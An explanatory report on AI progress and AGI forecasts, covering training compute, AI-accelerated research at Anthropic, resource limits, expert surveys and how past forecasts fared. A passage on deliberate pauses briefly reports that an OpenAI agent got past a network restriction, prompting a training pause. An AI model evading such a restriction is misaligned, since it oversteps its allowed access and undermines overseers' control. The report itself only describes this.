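Developers have improved models partly by using more computation in training. Training a standard network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, took about 6 × 10²³ operations. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold every year.

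Returns on training computation diminish. The Chinchilla researchers fitted an equation for a model's average error in predicting text. Some of that error is unavoidable because text is partly unpredictable. Depending on the fit, halving the rest takes 50 to 90 times as much computation, or nearly three years of growth in training computation at the rate Epoch measured.

Better algorithms let developers get more from the same computation. Epoch found that the computation needed to reach a given level of text prediction halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold efficiency gain each year. If training computation also grows 4.5-fold in a year, the combined effect is like having nearly 13 times as much computation.

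OpenAI recently published figures that help separate these causes. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare models by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token after its initial training. A perplexity of 5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore came from later training and from models that reason before they answer. Initial training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gain from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was large. Ord suspects that this pattern comes from how OpenAI measured perplexity, and OpenAI admits that it had little text to test on.

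### AI systems that speed up AI research

AI research is reasoning work, so better models may help produce better models. Anthropic reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It also said at the time that it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

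*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the public version of a report by four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was about twice the earlier pace, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

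METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of that use was people working with AI assistance, not agents working alone.

In informal Slack polls, staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, and even accurate answers would be compatible with a doubling of overall speed. If people can do half of their work 12 times faster and the other half no faster, the whole job takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12, or 54%, of the original time, so they work only 1.85 times as fast overall. Faster coding does not shorten the wait for experiments to finish, for example.

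METR's conclusion is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help competitors speed up their own research. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics questioned how well METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

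The public data can be interpreted in other ways. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user fitted them fairly well with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump from a bigger model would not keep repeating by itself. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR also warned that the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that an index of easily checked tasks may exaggerate the real improvement.

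Whether AI progress keeps accelerating depends on whether AI speeds up research by more than the problems get harder. Suppose one doubling in AI ability takes 12 months, and each later doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the one before because the easy ideas have gone. If each doubling also makes research twice as fast, the next one takes nine months and the one after that takes under seven. If it makes research only 1.25 times as fast, the next takes 14.4 months and progress slows. A single year of acceleration is not enough to measure either the speedup or the added difficulty well.

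OpenAI staff said people had supplied most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. One researcher thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

### Data, power, chips and money

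Epoch estimated in 2024 that people had published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens. Developers can partly get around this limit by using models to generate training material, which works best when a program can check the answers and discard wrong ones. ARC Prize suspects developers did this with its puzzles.

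The supply of electricity and chips limits the size of training runs, and software cannot easily avoid that limit. In 2025, Epoch and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest training run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts, while a large nuclear reactor produces about one. Splitting a run between sites helps because no single site then has to supply all the power. An earlier Epoch study concluded that power and chip production would probably allow training runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's by 2030. If so, physical limits need not stop the growth before then, although they could make it much more expensive.

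METR saw no sign at Anthropic that data, computation or a lack of new ideas would prevent further progress within 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

Money may run short before electricity does. Epoch found that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a cost of $1 billion would grow to about $80 billion in five years and over $6 trillion in ten, which is more than Germany's annual output. Spending growth must therefore slow at some point, unless AI itself makes the economy grow far faster.

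Ord also makes an economic argument about reasoning models. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but it pays for longer reasoning every time someone asks a question. Ord noted that in OpenAI's early charts for o1, the score on a mathematics contest rose steadily with each tenfold increase in computation. Reinforcement learning needed roughly 10,000 times as much computation to produce the gain that 100 times as much produced at answer time. Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the training budget, but once it is a large part, each further tenfold increase multiplies most of the budget by ten.

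The strength of this argument depends on prices. The cost of reaching any fixed level of performance has fallen very quickly, so reasoning that is too expensive this year may be cheap next year. Initial training has also started to improve again, and longer reasoning is no longer the only source of gains. OpenAI's own use suggests that agents are still fairly cheap per hour. In October its median researcher used $2,400 of agent time a day at list prices. If that bought the 5.7 eight-hour agent days reported per researcher, each hour cost about $53. A skilled engineer costs more, but agents fail at more than half of the tasks that take two to four hours, and someone has to find the failures.

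### Judgement and deliberate pauses

Progress may also slow on tasks whose results no program can check. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are the clearest recent examples of a capability gap, since designing a good test is ordinary work for METR's researchers.

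Skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over to other tasks, since planning, noticing mistakes and keeping track of a long job are useful for writing a report as well as for writing code. Results so far suggest that some skills do carry over, but they don't show how much. Newsroom America quotes the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thinks researchers need to do much more work to understand the shortfall.

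Companies can also stop on purpose. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. After an agent got past a network restriction in September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point on Epoch's index, so a pause has to last months to clearly affect the trend. A company that stops alone may fall behind its competitors, which gives it a reason to start again.

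A joint slowdown would need a measure that every company accepts. Pachocki offered perplexity partly for this purpose, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes companies can agree on common limits. But a limit on perplexity would leave a loophole. It would hardly have been noticeable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, when OpenAI's models improved enormously through later training and longer reasoning.

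### What a trend line can establish

The measurements show that progress on well-specified software tasks continued through 2025 and into early 2026. Further progress on similar tasks is likely in the short run, because the trend has held through several changes in how developers train models. The measurements cannot show where the trend will end, because an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first. METR found that tiny differences in the early data would lead to very different ceilings.

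Even without a ceiling, the date at which models could complete a month-long task depends heavily on the assumed doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings above Opus 4.6's 50% horizon of 12 hours. If growth is counted from February 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in January 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, June 2027 with 131 days, and February 2028 with 196 days.

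The choice of success rate and tasks matters even more. A horizon of 16 minutes, measured at an 80% success rate on real work, would have to double 9.3 times to reach a month. That would take a little over three years if it doubled every 131 days, or about 14 years at the rate implied by OpenAI's figures for March and October. Neither figure is a reliable forecast, since the slower rate comes from a difference of only three or four minutes between two rough estimates.

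No point on METR's time-horizon scale marks human level. Skilled people also fail at long tasks, and METR sets each task's length using only the times of those who succeed. A model with a one-month horizon at a 50% success rate might be better than most programmers at work with clear instructions, yet less useful than a new colleague who asks what the client meant. It might also have needed more experience than a person to learn its skills, which the time horizon would not show because it depends only on whether the finished task passes the check.

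## What experts and forecasters expect

Researchers, forecasters and company leaders have predicted when AI will match people. Their dates range from 2027 to the end of the century, partly because they disagree about the technology and partly because they answered different questions.

### A survey of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of the responses.

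The main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which AI Impacts calls high-level machine intelligence. The combined answers give a 50% chance by 2042, but most respondents would not necessarily choose that date themselves. If three researchers put the chance by 2042 at 90%, 45% and 15%, the average is 50%, although one is nearly certain and another thinks it unlikely. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both the fitting and the combining involve choices that can change the final date.

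The sample may be biased in either direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But people at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts used. Respondents also answered two years ago, before any model had reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

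Expected dates have sometimes moved later from one survey to the next. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the typical respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts' first survey, three years after that one, gave 2061. The two surveys had different respondents and definitions, so researchers had not necessarily become more pessimistic.

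### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every occupation, and their dates are much later.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

This makes little sense if people take both questions literally. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The difference is too large to come from a few odd answers, since the 2116 date in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* comes from 774 responses. AI Impacts does not know the full explanation. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi called the 2023 edition "a very large survey full of contradictions".

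One possible explanation is that "every task" makes people think of things computers do, while "every occupation" makes them think of work like a nurse calming a frightened patient. People may also confuse what machines could do with what employers will have them do. The blogger Scott Alexander separates the two in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He gives a 50% chance that AI will be capable of 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but only a 50% chance that it will actually be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after that.

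Neither wording is obviously the right one, so 2042 and 2098 are about equally good estimates of what these researchers expect. The direction of change is more reliable than either date, because both dates moved earlier in each of the last two surveys.

### Panels and platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about an AI system that anyone can buy and that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as paying a person to do the same work.

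In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

People often quote the year 2050 without the condition. Multiplying the 80% chance that the condition is met by the 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2050 if it is met gives an overall chance of 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% around 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%. These estimates are rough because medians from separate questions do not combine exactly.

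The question also asks what other panellists will agree on, which is not quite the same as what will be true. An expert who expects AGI in 2040 may think her colleagues will argue about it until 2045. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes an earlier question that caused more confusion. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly, and the institute first presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. But an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel will give that answer and also certain that they will be wrong. The institute later corrected its report.

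Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, expect much earlier dates. On 26 July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. In 2020, the Metaculus estimate was about 50 years away, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). To qualify, a single system has to pass a two-hour conversation test against expert judges, answer exam questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car with a robot.

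The Metaculus target includes a robot, which makes it harder than the institute's in one respect, yet its forecast is nearly two decades earlier. Its other three requirements are fixed tests, which developers can prepare for, while the institute's definition covers every desk job. The forecasts also come from different people. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, so those who follow AI closely and expect a lot from it may be more likely to take part.

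### A forecast that moved four years and back

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceed people. In December 2025, the group released a new model that took more account of limits on power, data centres and chips, and its dates were about four years later. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the model's typical dates as May 2031 for fully automated coding and July 2034 for AI far beyond human intelligence. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the group judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as in its scenario.

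On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates back to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" that year, unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

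METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason for the change. The group calculated from the report that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would have been without AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. The group then estimated in several ways when the superhuman researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rate of improvement in models' research judgement gives July or September 2027. Extending staff's estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, adjusted to match the 1.7 figure, gives February 2027.

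Most of these results rely on data about one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. METR was unsure how much Anthropic had sped up and put little weight on staff's estimates. Lifland and colleagues also say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. Changing a forecast when important evidence arrives is reasonable, but a forecast that has moved by about four years twice within a year could easily move again.

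### Whether current methods are enough

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report that included a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about only one route to AGI, so respondents who doubted that route could still have expected AGI to arrive soon by another, although sceptics often cite the result as evidence that AGI is far off.

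In a more recent poll, conducted between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers how and when AGI might be reached. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports the results. In the poll, AGI meant a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-educated person, including tasks it was not trained for.

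- 22.3% said AGI already exists.
- 24.3% expected it within two years.
- 19.4% expected it in three to five years.
- 3.9% said nobody can build it.

In the same poll, 52.4% said that AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be. The first three groups in the list add up to 66% who think AGI exists or will exist within five years. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of respondents must hold both views. These respondents doubt current methods but expect a breakthrough soon. The poll is too small to support strong conclusions about researchers in general.

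The meaning of "current methods" also changes over time. In early 2025, a doubter might have taken the term to mean larger models trained on more text. Most of the progress since then has come from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better harnesses, and people can disagree about whether those count as scaling or as something new.

### Reasons to expect a lasting gap

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks text leaves out too much of what people know about the world, and that a mind needs a world model, which predicts what will happen in the physical world after an action. A person filling a cup knows it will overflow if she keeps pouring, though she cannot predict where each drop will land. LeCun wants to train networks on video to make this kind of rough prediction and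 ignore unpredictable details.

In his best-known example, from 2022, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. But a year later, GPT-4 could answer such questions. LeCun's supporters can reply that clearing a table is much harder than answering a question about one, and that the best models still misread simple pictures.

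The psychologist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks do well on cases that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. A child who understands addition can add any two numbers because the rule uses variables, which can stand for any number. Marcus thinks reliable AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules like this one. AI systems can sometimes complete long jobs but don't do so dependably, which supports his concern about reliability.

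The strongest reply to Marcus is that AI systems now use symbols while keeping the language model. They write and run programs, and check their proofs in Lean. McCoy and colleagues also found something like symbols and roles inside the models. Marcus sees this tool use as support for his view, and he has a point, since he had recommended hybrid systems for years. But if such hybrids are enough, his argument is no reason to expect a long delay.

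François Chollet judges AI systems by how efficiently they adapt to something new. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weakened the case that language models cannot do this, although his foundation does not regard the results as proof of AGI. In August 2025, Chollet said he had shortened his estimate of the time until AGI from ten years to about five.

Alexander also gives reasons for delay that do not depend on any theory of the mind. Improvement may be harder near the top of the human range, where there is less to learn from. Models may also need to learn continuously on the job in a way that notes cannot replace. A worldwide shortage of computing power, which he predicts for around 2028, may slow research more than he expects.

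### Reasons to expect it to close soon

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, bases his early dates on a feedback loop in which AI that writes software speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he said the industry was six to 12 months from AI doing most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Kokotajlo expects the same loop to run faster, so his group's dates for automating research and for automating all office work are close together.

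If AI becomes good enough at AI research, even without being good at everything else, it can help develop whatever methods are missing, such as continual learning or LeCun's world models. This is the optimists' strongest answer to people who say AGI needs a breakthrough.

The sceptics' strongest reply is that research depends on judging which questions are worth asking, and that models are worst at this, as METR's November tests suggested. If good ideas or computing power are scarce, automating the rest of the work will bring a one-off gain rather than a loop that keeps accelerating.

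Amodei and Pachocki have a financial interest in early dates, because investors will pay more for a company that seems close to AGI. That does not fully explain what they say. Amodei has also called for the industry to slow down, which is unlikely to attract investors, although a warning about a product's power can also work as advertising. Several people who don't work at AI companies also take the loop seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark as co-authors, along with the academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

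The others also have interests. LeCun and Chollet have both founded companies that work on alternatives to today's language models. Kokotajlo's group campaigns for a pause, and early dates make a pause seem more urgent. Not all company leaders give the earliest dates. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has put the chance of AGI by 2030 at about 50%, TechBullion reports.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

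Two recent attempts to score AI forecasts reached nearly opposite conclusions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over 18 months superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated the pace of progress, experts had underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) had settled five well-known predictions by 4 September, and four of them were too fast. The table combines some of their cases with others.

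| Forecast | Made in | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion within ten years (Herbert Simon and Allen Newell) | 1958 | Happened in 1997, 29 years late |
| AI will make radiologists obsolete by about 2021 (Hinton) | 2016 | Hospitals still train and employ them |
| 2.3% chance (superforecasters) or 8.6% chance (experts) of AI gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | Happened in July 2025 |
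| AI will be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Elon Musk) | 2024 | Did not happen |
| AI will solve a major open mathematical problem around 2054 (median in AI Impacts' survey) | December 2024 | Happened in September 2026, about 28 years early, if mathematicians accept the Navier–Stokes proof |
| AI will write 90% of code within six months (Amodei) | March 2025 | Over 80% at his own company 14 months later |
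| The best score on FrontierMath will be 32% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 |
| The longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 will be 3.4 hours (median expert) | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). A single surprise does not prove that a probability was wrong, since events with a 2.3% chance happen about one time in 43. But the same groups' forecasts were also too low on other tests. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The median expert forecast for 2026 was a score of 14% on a set of hard programming problems, and models had already reached 33%.

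The two scorecards differ mainly because they cover different kinds of forecast. Most of Todd's cases are test scores, which rose faster than forecasters expected. The ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions, and three of its four misses overestimated how quickly AI would take over jobs or a large part of the work in them. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far. Forecasts of sales were too low, however. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

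The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics, and people who doubted AI were not the only ones to make them. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. He says that Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the progress, and that Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Experts disagreed widely even in 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

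Todd suggests a rule of thumb that when company leaders say something will happen in six months, it will take six to 18. Amodei's forecast about code roughly fits this at Anthropic, where AI was writing close to 90% of the code after 14 months. The rule works badly for Musk, who predicted AGI by 2025, then by 2026. It also comes from a period of unusually fast progress and may fail if progress slows.

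Results that a program or a mathematician can check have come sooner than forecasters expected, but changes to whole jobs have taken longer. Most definitions of AGI require both, so high test scores arriving early doesn't mean that AGI will too. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates but none seemed especially reliable.

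Some current forecasts can soon be checked. Amodei's window for software engineering ends in January 2027, and the AI Futures Project expects its superhuman researcher by the end of that year. The institute's median superforecaster expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, and its median expert expects this by 2030.
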